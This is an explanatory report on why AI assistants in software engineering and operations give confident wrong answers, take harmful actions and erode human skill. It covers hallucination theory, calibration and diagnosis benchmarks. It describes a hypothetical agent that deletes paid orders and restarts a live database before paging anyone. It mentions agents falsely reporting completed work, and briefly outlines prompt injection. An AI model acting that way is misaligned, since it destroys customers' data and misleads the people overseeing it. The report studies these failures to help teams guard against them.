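# How AI assistants fail in engineering and operations: wrong answers, harmful actions and loss of human skill

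## What do AI assistants do in engineering and operations, and in what three ways do they fail?

AI assistants are programs that use large language models to answer questions or carry out tasks for professionals. In engineering, they write, explain and correct code. In operations, the work of keeping computer systems running once customers depend on them, they help find out why something has broken, and some can also repair it. They fail in three ways: they give wrong answers with full confidence, they take actions that break systems or destroy data, and they weaken the skills of the people who rely on them.

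### Models, assistants and agents

A large language model takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by how likely it is to follow what came before. It learns to do this from examples, not from hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make such a model. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of examples from across the internet. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections so that later attempts are slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples from a particular field and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, as it can with much code and mathematics. The resulting model contains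 patterns, not a table of facts, which is partly why its false statements can read exactly like its true ones.

A model becomes an assistant when developers connect it to other parts, such as a chat window, a search engine or a company's documents. If the assistant only advises, its text goes to a person, and nothing else changes until that person acts on it.

An AI agent is an assistant that can act as well as answer. Its developers give the model tools, such as the ability to run commands or edit files, and add software, usually called "scaffolding", that operates them. The model produces a command, and the scaffolding runs it and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. The same model can be used in both an adviser and an agent. If a disk is full, an adviser prints the command that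 deletes old files and leaves a person to run it, while an agent runs the command itself.

### How widely professionals use them

Most programmers now use AI coding agents every week. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used them at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily, based on a survey of more than 15,000 developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains, which sells programming tools and AI products, weighted the answers to resemble the world's developers. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports lower use in an April poll, with 37% of respondents using agents at work daily, up from 14% in 2025. Daily use was only 40% even among the developers in that poll, so its inclusion of students, academics and executives explains little of the gap. Differences in wording, timing and recruitment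 probably explain more.

Stack Overflow's larger annual survey should also be read with care. Its respondents are volunteers, who mostly found it through Stack Overflow's own channels, and its question about AI use changed in 2026 (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). It is still the best guide to what people do with the tools. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) lists the main uses as generating code in areas the developer already knows (67%) and debugging (61%). Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems in production, meaning the live systems and data that customers depend on. So most developers use AI at a stage where they can still catch a mistake before it affects customers.

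Operations specialists seem to have gone further in adopting AI. *SRE teams take on wider AI oversight in production* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey of 919 IT leaders by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Half reported using AI-powered tools for automated incident work. The survey covered large enterprises, so it provides little evidence about smaller firms.

Users mostly like the tools but trust them only within limits. In the full results from Stack Overflow (2026), 62% view AI tools favourably, 48% trust the output when they can easily verify it, and just under 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. The time savings are less certain. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which 68% of developers reported in 2025 that AI saved them at least ten hours a week,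 but only 26% reported the same in 2026. The drop could reflect a different mix of respondents as well as disappointment, and saving a quarter of developers more than a working day each week is still a large benefit.

### One incident, from alert to review

An incident is an event that disrupts a service or damages data and needs a response. In a hypothetical example, customers of an online shop suddenly cannot pay at two in the morning.

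The first sign is an alert, which monitoring software sends when a measurement such as error rate or response time crosses a limit. A single fault can set off many alerts. *AI-Assisted Incident Response*, a practitioner's guide, describes a failing group of databases that triggers more than 200, because every dependent service, measurement and region has its own. The engineer on call has to work out which alerts matter, and often few do. In a survey that Carrier Management (2026) covered, 77% of on-call teams received at least ten alerts a day, and 57% of respondents said that fewer than 30% of the alerts called for any action.

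An assistant first helps here by grouping alerts that arrived together or that come from systems which depend on one another, and presenting them as one problem. According to the guide, this is the most mature use of AI in incident work. At the shop, the assistant reduces forty alerts to a single line about the checkout.

The engineer then looks for the original fault, which is called root cause analysis and can take most of the night. This involves reading the logs (the running record that programs keep of what they do), checking what has changed recently and comparing the symptoms with past incidents. An assistant can fetch the relevant log lines, recent software releases and earlier incidents within seconds, and then suggest a cause. Respondents to Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) saw a use for AI in spotting anomalies and assisting with root cause analysis, but worried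 about letting it act without oversight. At the shop, the assistant's brief shows that a new version of the checkout program went live twenty minutes before the first error. The new version reduced the number of allowed database connections from a hundred to ten. The engineer checks the setting and agrees that it caused the errors.

Then she has to fix it. Remediation is any action meant to end an incident or repair its cause. The quickest is often a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier working state, in this case by restoring the old version of the checkout program. An adviser can find the right steps in the team's runbook, its written instructions for known faults, and an agent with the right permissions can carry them out.

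Actions differ in how much they can damage and how easily people can undo them. Engineers call the amount of a system that one action can damage its blast radius. Restarting one copy of a program affects little else, while a change to the customer database can affect every customer at once. A rollback restores a program in minutes, but it does not bring back deleted records unless somebody kept a copy. The practitioner's guide therefore recommends letting agents read logs freely, making them wait for a person's click before restarting a service, and having a person review any irreversible step in full. An approval gate is a point where an action waits until a person allows it.

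Once customers can pay again, the team reviews what happened. The faulty release started the trouble, but the team looks further back and finds that somebody had copied the setting from a test system and that no automatic check looked for it. An assistant can draft the timeline and the summary. The engineers still have to argue over the draft, and those arguments are one way they learn how their own system works.

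When all of this works, it saves considerable time. The guide cites a 40% cut in the average time to resolve an incident where teams had integrated AI well, and some teams that cut investigations from two hours to under thirty minutes. It also cites organisations that spent more than a million dollars on such tools and saw routine manual work rise from 25% to 30% of engineering time, because people now had to verify the output. These numbers are second-hand, and some probably come from vendors, so they are better evidence of the direction of each change than of its size.

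Some engineers want to go much further. Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, argues that agents should respond first to incidents and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, is wary of the proposal but expects some teams to adopt it and the agents to succeed in many cases.

### Wrong answers, harmful actions and lost skills

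A wrong answer is an error in an assistant's statements. The kind that causes the most trouble is the hallucination, a plausible statement, given without any warning of doubt, that is false or unsupported. *AI-Assisted Incident Response* describes a case in which graphics chips working together in a large system stopped communicating properly. The model's diagnosis was broken hardware, but the real cause was one wrong configuration value. The engineers believed the model and lost thirty minutes. The answer did harm only because they acted on it, and checking it first could have caught the mistake. Accepting an assistant's output when one should have checked or rejected it is called over-reliance.

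A harmful action is an error in what an agent does. The agent may delete the wrong files, overwrite a good configuration or restart a service that should have stayed up. A wrong diagnosis can lead to this, but so can a correct diagnosis followed by a command that affects more than it should. The agent may also take an out-of-scope action, which goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agents as a heightened risk because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm. An engineer can question bad advice before acting on it, but may read about a deletion only after it has happened.

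Agents sometimes report that they have done, tested or reverted something when they have not. These false completion reports fall between wrong answers and harmful actions. They are wrong answers about the agent's own work, but they can leave a team believing that a damaged system is intact.

Loss of skill, or deskilling, is a change in the person, who loses a skill through disuse. It can happen even when every output is correct. If anything, a reliable assistant makes it more likely, because the person steps in less often and so gets less practice. No alert goes off, and the loss shows only when the assistant is unavailable or mistaken and somebody has to do the work unaided. A newcomer who never learned the skill is not deskilled in the strict sense, but the result is much the same when they have to work without the assistant.

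Deskilling is different from over-reliance, though the two are easily confused. An engineer who accepts a bad diagnosis because she is exhausted has relied on the assistant too much, but she still has her skills and would see the mistake after a night's sleep. A deskilled engineer would miss it even when rested. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly separates human problems from technical ones. It lists fabricated information, flawed code and agents' errors under malfunctions. It lists weaker critical thinking under risks to human autonomy, along with "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. This distinction matters in practice because a better model can reduce malfunctions while leaving the human problems unchanged or making them worse.

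All three failures happen without anyone intending harm. This distinguishes them from misuse, where a person uses an assistant to do harm, and from attacks on the assistant itself. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user. Attacks need their own defences and are outside the scope of this report. If an agent bypasses a security barrier only to finish its assigned task, and no attacker is involved, that counts as an out-of-scope action rather than an attack.

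### How one failure leads to another

A year later, the assistant at the invented shop has been right so often that the team has made it an agent, with permission to change the live database. One night payments start to fail again, this time because a security certificate on the link to the payment company has expired. The agent says, without expressing any doubt, that abandoned shopping carts have clogged the database, which sounds reasonable because there are millions of them. It deletes every cart more than an hour old from a table that also holds orders customers have paid for but the warehouse has not yet shipped.

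Payments are still failing, so the agent restarts the database, which takes down the rest of the shop. It pages the engineer only after that. A year earlier she would have opened the logs, where almost every line contains the word "certificate". She is now used to reading summaries, so she reads the summary instead and spends an hour on the database. The last backup is from midnight, and the orders placed since then are lost.

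Hochstein worries about using agents as first responders because the incidents an agent can't resolve will tend to be the complicated ones, and its failed repairs may complicate them further before anyone is called. The people called in then have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has changed since, possibly while the agent is still attempting repairs.

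## Why do AI assistants give confident wrong answers?

AI assistants give confident wrong answers for two main reasons. Pre-training teaches a language model to produce likely text, whether or not it is true, and most of the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance. In operations work, other causes include the need for facts that no public text contains and the way agents tend to stop at the first plausible fault.

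### Likely text and rare facts

Predicting likely text works very well for spelling and grammar, because the same patterns recur millions of times in the training data and carry over to new sentences. It works badly for a stranger's birthday, because no pattern in the data leads to the right date. A date is still very likely to follow "was born on", so the model produces one.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. For the version later published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), they asked what the obscure abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of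 an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers looked plausible but were wrong.

Models are much more likely to get a fact wrong if it appears rarely in their training data. They rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the data repeat it constantly, but a date from an obituary may appear only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links the error rate to such one-off facts, using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, roughly a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be missing from the data. A model that answers questions about those missing birthdays can only guess, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

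The 2025 paper extends this result to models that can answer "I don't know". For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least the share of one-off facts minus three terms: 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers; (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples; and δ, a measure of miscalibration discussed below. With 364 possible wrong dates and a hundred million examples, the first two terms total about 2 percentage points. If δ is negligible, a one-off share of 20% therefore implies errors on at least about 18% of questions.

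In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that the hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples lowered the rate, by half in some cases, but made the model less well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

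Some wrong answers have causes other than the rarity of a fact. Invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though books and articles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Other errors come from the way models handle text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it repeatedly answered "2" or "3", probably because models process text in fragments of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, one. A better model can therefore fix some kinds of wrong answer, but reasoning cannot recover an arbitrary date that was missing from the training data.

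### Why writing true statements is harder than checking them

Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general bound that covers every kind of error. It compares generating an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid, which seems easier.

Take all the plausible answers to a type of question and split them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then build a true-or-false quiz. Half its items are valid answers, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. It marks an answer as valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The bound is then:

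generation error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from how the quiz is built. Each false answer appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly marks one as valid, it must give that answer a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the answer more than twice as often as the quiz contains it. The model can also wrongly reject a valid answer because it gives that answer too little probability. If the model's total probability for low-scoring answers is about right, the probability missing from those valid answers must have gone to false ones.

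δ measures how far the model is from meeting that condition. It is the gap between the share of probability that the model puts on its high-scoring answers and the share that the training data put on them. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because when the gap is large, scaling those probabilities up or down could alone improve the model's predictions.

Suppose a model gets 30% of the quiz wrong on birthdays. There are two acceptable answers (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If δ is 0.02, the model must generate errors at least 57% of the time. The bound is weak when there are few possible wrong answers. With one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is uninformative, though a separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions. The bound also assumes error-free training data, which favors the model because real data contain many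 falsehoods that it can repeat.

The bound applies to models that have only been pre-trained. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, which the bound allows because the model's δ would be large. Post-training could therefore remove hallucinations in principle, and it has removed many.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with only a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

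Suppose instead that the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. To make this the best policy, the penalty for a wrong answer must be t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. Here that is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, but the *Nature* version does not repeat the error.) The guess with a 20% chance of being right now averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, compared with 0 for abstaining. At exactly 75% confidence, answering and abstaining have the same average score, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

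Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, a programming test built from real software problems, where a broken fix scores the same as admitting that the model could not find a fix. The tenth test, WildBench, gives some credit, but its instructions could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

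They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini had the higher accuracy here, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from declining to answer, since it was slightly more accurate than o4-mini when both were told to guess.

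Judging models only by accuracy can also discourage developers from adopting a fix that reduces errors. The same researchers had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

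This is good evidence that the tests reward guessing. It is weaker evidence of how much the tests contribute to guessing in released models, because none of the researchers trained the same model under both kinds of scoring. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, released GPT-5-mini even though it declined most of these questions, so developers do sometimes accept a lower accuracy score.

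### Causes particular to operations work

The theory of rare facts is especially relevant inside a company. Which team owns a service, what a server's name means and why somebody raised a limit last spring may be written down only in private documents, or nowhere. For a model trained on public text, these facts are even rarer than one-offs, because they never appear in its training data. But public text is full of service names, port numbers and connection limits, so the model can easily produce a plausible value that belongs to somebody else's system. An engineer who asks about an internal abbreviation can get an invented meaning, much like those given for PGGB.

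Giving the assistant the company's own documents supplies many of the missing facts, but it also brings in outdated ones. A runbook may name a database that the team replaced a year ago. Nothing in its wording will show this, so an assistant can repeat the runbook accurately and still be wrong about the current system. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model limited to static or historical data may fail to adapt to a system's current state. This warning comes from the paper's review of earlier designs, and the paper did not measure how often the problem occurs.

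Long sessions can lead to wrong answers because a model works only from the text it receives, and its context window limits how much text that can be. An incident can produce far more than will fit. Riddell and colleagues had to compress their logs for this reason, and kept only the first example of each frequently repeated message. Software that runs an agent for hours may similarly drop or summarise the early part of the session. If the engineer wrote at the start that the second database is a copy and its errors are harmless, and the summary leaves this out, the agent may later diagnose those errors as the cause. It will give no warning, because the remaining text doesn't show that anything was left out.

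Another cause is that agents settle on the first plausible explanation. In *SREGym* (2026), a set of simulated failures for testing operations agents, researchers ran an agent called Stratus and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In one scenario, neither agent inspected the faulty component in any run. Both found something else that looked wrong, named it as the root cause and stopped. In another case, an agent blamed a memory limit and raised it, which did nothing for the real fault. During one run, it mentioned the command behind that fault, a password setting, several times as a possible cause but still blamed the memory limit.

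In this last run, the agent had the information it needed. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes a similar failure in technical troubleshooting, where several causes can fit the same symptoms. A model may generate the right explanation among its candidates and then fail to select it. This probably happens partly because of how models produce text. Once a transcript contains "the root cause is the memory limit", text that agrees with this becomes a more likely continuation than text that reopens the question.

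Other researchers have found that different agents also fix on a single early cause. Riddell and colleagues ran six openly available models through 48,000 simulated failure scenarios and included this among 16 types of faulty reasoning. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents diagnosing systems made of many small services, describes it too, along with two other habits. Some agents filled gaps in the evidence by inventing a cause outside the permitted list. Others abandoned a whole source of evidence after a query to it failed or came back empty. An engineer who reads only the final diagnosis can't see any of this, because it reads much the same whether the agent checked one component or twenty.

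### How well confidence matches correctness

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a model's stated confidence is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. An engineer using such a model could act quickly on diagnoses given with 95% confidence and check those given with 60%.

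Kalai and colleagues use "calibrated" in a slightly different sense. In their bound, a model is calibrated if its probabilities for pieces of text match the training data. A model that declines doubtful questions no longer matches the data, but it is a better model. They want a model to answer when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstain when it is below.

Post-training seems to damage calibration. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Reinforcement learning is the stage that rewards preferred outputs. Vempala (2025), in a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes such damage to post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

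Results for newer models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so an answer given with 90% confidence is penalized 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better. Two models beat the human tester, which is encouraging, but only one person was tested.

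Small models' stated confidence is much less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right. Companies that run a small model on their own machines probably can't rely on its confidence figures at all.

The leading models were also overconfident when Kalai and colleagues tested them in February 2026. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model released since then, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They had it choose 100 open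 conjectures in geometry that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach, and give each a probability of success. It then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. In pairs of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher rating about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An engineer can use such a ranking to decide which of several answers to check first, even if every probability in it is too high.

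Some of the overconfidence may arise when a model puts its confidence into words. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models they studied. The signal behind the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it, with a similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. A model can therefore contain usable information about its reliability that its stated confidence barely reflects. However, trivia and geometry are very different from production faults, and an agent that never opened the right log may have no internal signal that anything is wrong.

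### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known argument that hallucination can never be eliminated. It defines a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct output, and counts any mismatch as hallucination. The proof numbers all the models in some class and all the possible questions, then chooses a correct answer to question 1 that differs from model 1's answer, a correct answer to question 2 that differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, and a slightly different construction makes every model wrong infinitely often. Better training or design doesn't help, because the proof assumes nothing about either.

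The proof is sound, but it defines hallucination so that "I don't know" counts as one unless it happens to be the one correct output. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and decline all others, without ever stating a falsehood. They are right that hallucination, in the ordinary sense of the word, is not inevitable. It is harder to build a system that abstains when it should and is still useful.

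In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object to the practical reading of the theorem on other grounds. A model could fail on infinitely many questions that nobody will ever ask, such as those with more text than a whole library. They prove that with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be brought as close to zero as desired. Operations teams will struggle to meet the data requirement, because their systems change every day and some of the facts they need are only hours old.

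Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that abandoning calibration is not enough to prevent a model from making false statements. If a model makes any statements absent from its training data, some will, with high probability, be false, and more data alone will not prevent this. The result assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the data. That assumption fits birthdays well, but not answers that can be worked out, such as sums or a diagnosis that an agent reaches from new logs.

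*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) proves that for many mathematical theories, no program can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all other statements. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have answers. Imamura notes that this worst-case result does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

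*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) calculates how much a system can gain by learning when to abstain, using the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues on idealised yes-or-no problems. In the worst case, abstaining gains nothing when the confidence threshold is 50% or lower. At best, it halves the expected loss at a threshold of 75% and cuts it to a fifth at 90%. The actual gain depends on what the system has to learn. It increases with the penalty for errors if the system is learning a rule with a single cut-off, such as "raise an alert above this temperature", but stays roughly constant if the rule applies only within a range and the system has plenty of examples.

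## How often are their answers wrong in engineering and operations work?

On simulated faults, the best AI assistants tested in October 2026 blamed the wrong component about one time in eight. Older models did worse, and three of them were wrong about three times in four when they explained real incidents from a short written summary. In an April 2026 test on code, 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages that leading models mentioned did not exist. No single error rate covers all this work, because each figure depends on what the assistant could look at and how strictly the testers defined a right answer.

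### Simulated faults

The most detailed results on diagnosis come from *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which has 754 test cases covering 57 types of fault. The cases use two demonstration systems, an online shop with 11 services called OnlineBoutique and a ticketing system with 41 called TrainTicket. The faults range from a wrong label that stops traffic reaching a service to a memory leak in a program's code.

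For each case, the researchers broke a live system, checked that the fault had taken effect, and recorded what twelve diagnostic tools returned. The agents later queried this recording, so every model investigated the same incident. A live test can't guarantee this because the same fault may be mild in one run and severe in the next. Each agent started with a description of the symptom, such as a failed payment, and had up to 20 steps to investigate. It then chose the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of allowed answers. Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which it got both right.

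The table gives joint accuracy in percent, for all faults and for the categories that the researchers had labelled hard in advance.

| Model | OnlineBoutique, all | OnlineBoutique, hard | TrainTicket, all | TrainTicket, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78 | 58 | 53 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73 | 57 | 63 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72 | 41 | 56 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 45 | 68 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 35 | 58 | 0 |
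| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66 | 27 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 26 | 42 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59 | 44 | 64 | 29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42 | 8 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39 | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 1 | 26 | 2 |

The averages are 59% on OnlineBoutique and 49% on TrainTicket, but results vary widely with difficulty. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy TrainTicket cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Easy faults tend to leave an explicit message, for example when a program cannot start because a password is missing. The hard TrainTicket faults are slowdowns, caused by an overloaded processor or a delayed network, in which every service can look healthy. An assistant's record on everyday faults is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do when nothing is obviously broken.

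Agents often found it easier to locate the faulty component than to identify the type of fault. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but the right type of fault in only 69%. On TrainTicket, however, some agents recognised a database failure but blamed the application that had logged the errors rather than the database it depended on.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had collected the evidence to support their answers. For each case, they listed the facts needed to confirm the cause, about three on average, and accepted different ways of establishing each one. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases, which is nearly half of its right answers.

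The researchers suspected that their lists might be too strict, so they read 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had found a telling error message but never traced it to its source. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. Only 5 had confirmed the cause by a valid method that wasn't on the lists. One agent correctly reported an artificial delay in a program's code without opening the code, which contained an instruction to sleep for three seconds.

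The list of allowed answers probably helps such guesses, because a model can match a familiar symptom to a label. An engineer in production has no such list, and a diagnosis of "wrong port" is not much use until somebody finds the right one. Qwen3-14B collected all the necessary facts and still gave the wrong diagnosis in about a fifth of cases.

The software around the model also affected the results. With a limit of 50 tool calls, GLM-5.1 reached 67% joint accuracy on TrainTicket when the researchers ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared with 55% in their basic agent. The share of investigations with complete evidence rose from 38% in the basic agent to 81% in Codex.

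### Newer models on the same kind of task

Several of the models in that table date from 2025, so the absolute scores are already old. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 on 90 cases from eight public datasets. Working inside Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol named the faulty component first in 87.0% of cases, averaged over three runs. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 85.6% and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna 68.9%. A random guess would be right 5.5% of the time. The study left out the most expensive models because of their cost, so the best achievable score may be higher.

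This test is more lenient than joint accuracy because the model did not have to identify the type of fault. The cases were also simpler than real incidents. Bi and colleagues kept 348 of 542 candidates as eligible, excluding those with several faults at once, those with no visible evidence of the fault, and those where the system was already malfunctioning. All three problems occur in real incidents, so the 13% error rate is better read as a minimum for this kind of work than as a forecast of what a team will see.

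A model can also give different answers to the same case. Over three runs, Luna's accuracy inside Codex was 62%, 69% and 76%, and it solved about a third of the cases in some runs but not in others. For Sol, this share was only 7% to 8%. One successful trial of a cheap model is therefore weak evidence that it will solve the next incident, while a strong model's results are mostly repeatable.

Older diagnostic agents with fixed procedures did much worse. On three mid-priced models, five published designs averaged between 16% and 53%, compared with 65% to 77% for simple set-ups that left the reasoning to the model. For example, a configuration fault had cut off a shop's inventory service, so the service received no calls and logged no errors, while the cart service that depended on it logged hundreds. Luna, which could choose what to search, found the refused connections in the cart's logs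 and correctly identified the inventory service. Two of the fixed designs wrongly identified the cart service. One never read the logs, and the other looked only at calls that services had received, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving them.

Even stronger models can identify the faulty service without fully understanding the fault. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the faulty service in 90% of 500 cases. In those correct cases, its account of how the fault had spread between services scored 0.67 out of 1, on a measure that combines the share of its stated links that were real with the share of real links that it found. In 86% of its 50 failures, it had misread which side of a call a measurement described, which can make a service affected by the fault look like the cause.

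Nobody has yet repeated Cloud-OpsBench's evidence check on the newest models. Sol examined fewer components than Luna and was right more often. It may have searched more efficiently or guessed better, and we can't tell which from the 87% figure.

### Real incidents, and scores that reward wrong answers

The cause of a simulated fault is known because somebody introduced it, but for real incidents researchers must rely on what engineers wrote afterwards. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the repair, had a model condense the rest, and asked eight models to supply the missing parts.

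They then graded a sample by hand, using 25 incidents from each provider and answers from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They graded 26.4% of the 375 root causes and 25.9% of the 375 suggested repairs as correct. Most of the answers graded correct were broadly right but lacked details, and only 7 of the 375 root causes matched the engineers' account precisely.

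These numbers are low partly because the task is close to impossible. One report in the collection says that Gmail delivered messages late around the world one day in April 2022. A configuration change caused the delay, but late email alone doesn't suggest that, and the models had no logs to consult. A careful engineer with the same summary would decline to name a cause, but the models declined in only 16 of the 375 cases. The result shows that these models usually answered when they couldn't investigate, but it is weak evidence of how well an assistant diagnoses when it can. All three are well behind current models, and the test would need repeating to show whether newer ones decline more often.

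Tran and colleagues also scored every answer automatically, using measures common in earlier research on incident reports. These measures compare an answer's wording with that of the engineers' account. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between, and divides its length by the texts' lengths.

Suppose the correct explanation of the shop's outage is "checkout failed because a configuration change cut database connections". If a model answers "checkout failed because a disk fault cut database connections", it has the cause wrong, but seven of its nine words match the correct explanation, so it scores 2 × 7/(9 + 9) = 0.78. The answer "someone edited a setting so too few links were allowed" is right, but it scores only 2 × 1/(10 + 9) = 0.11 because the one word it shares with the correct explanation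 is "a".

Real reports can lead to the same mistake because they usually describe a cause in the form "A happened due to B". B is the diagnosis, while A is only the symptom, which the model has just read in the summary and can repeat. In July 2022, for example, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic between machines. A model gave the cause as a failure of file uploads, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database", and its answer still scored well.

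Measures that compare meanings instead of exact words did little better. On BERTScore, one such measure, the three hand-graded models averaged about 79 to 82 out of 100 for root causes at every provider, although roughly three-quarters of the answers that people checked were wrong. Older claims that a model can diagnose incidents deserve little weight if they rely only on such scores.

### Which reasoning failures go with wrong diagnoses

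The 16 reasoning failures that Riddell and colleagues catalogued fall into three groups. Some are general, such as citing evidence that does not exist or contradicting an earlier statement. Others are specific to diagnosis, such as misreading a measurement or blaming the component that reported a symptom. The rest are procedural, such as repeating the same step without progress. The researchers used GPT-5 to label 3,073 investigations and found about five kinds of failure in a typical investigation. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled investigations and largely agreed with the labels.

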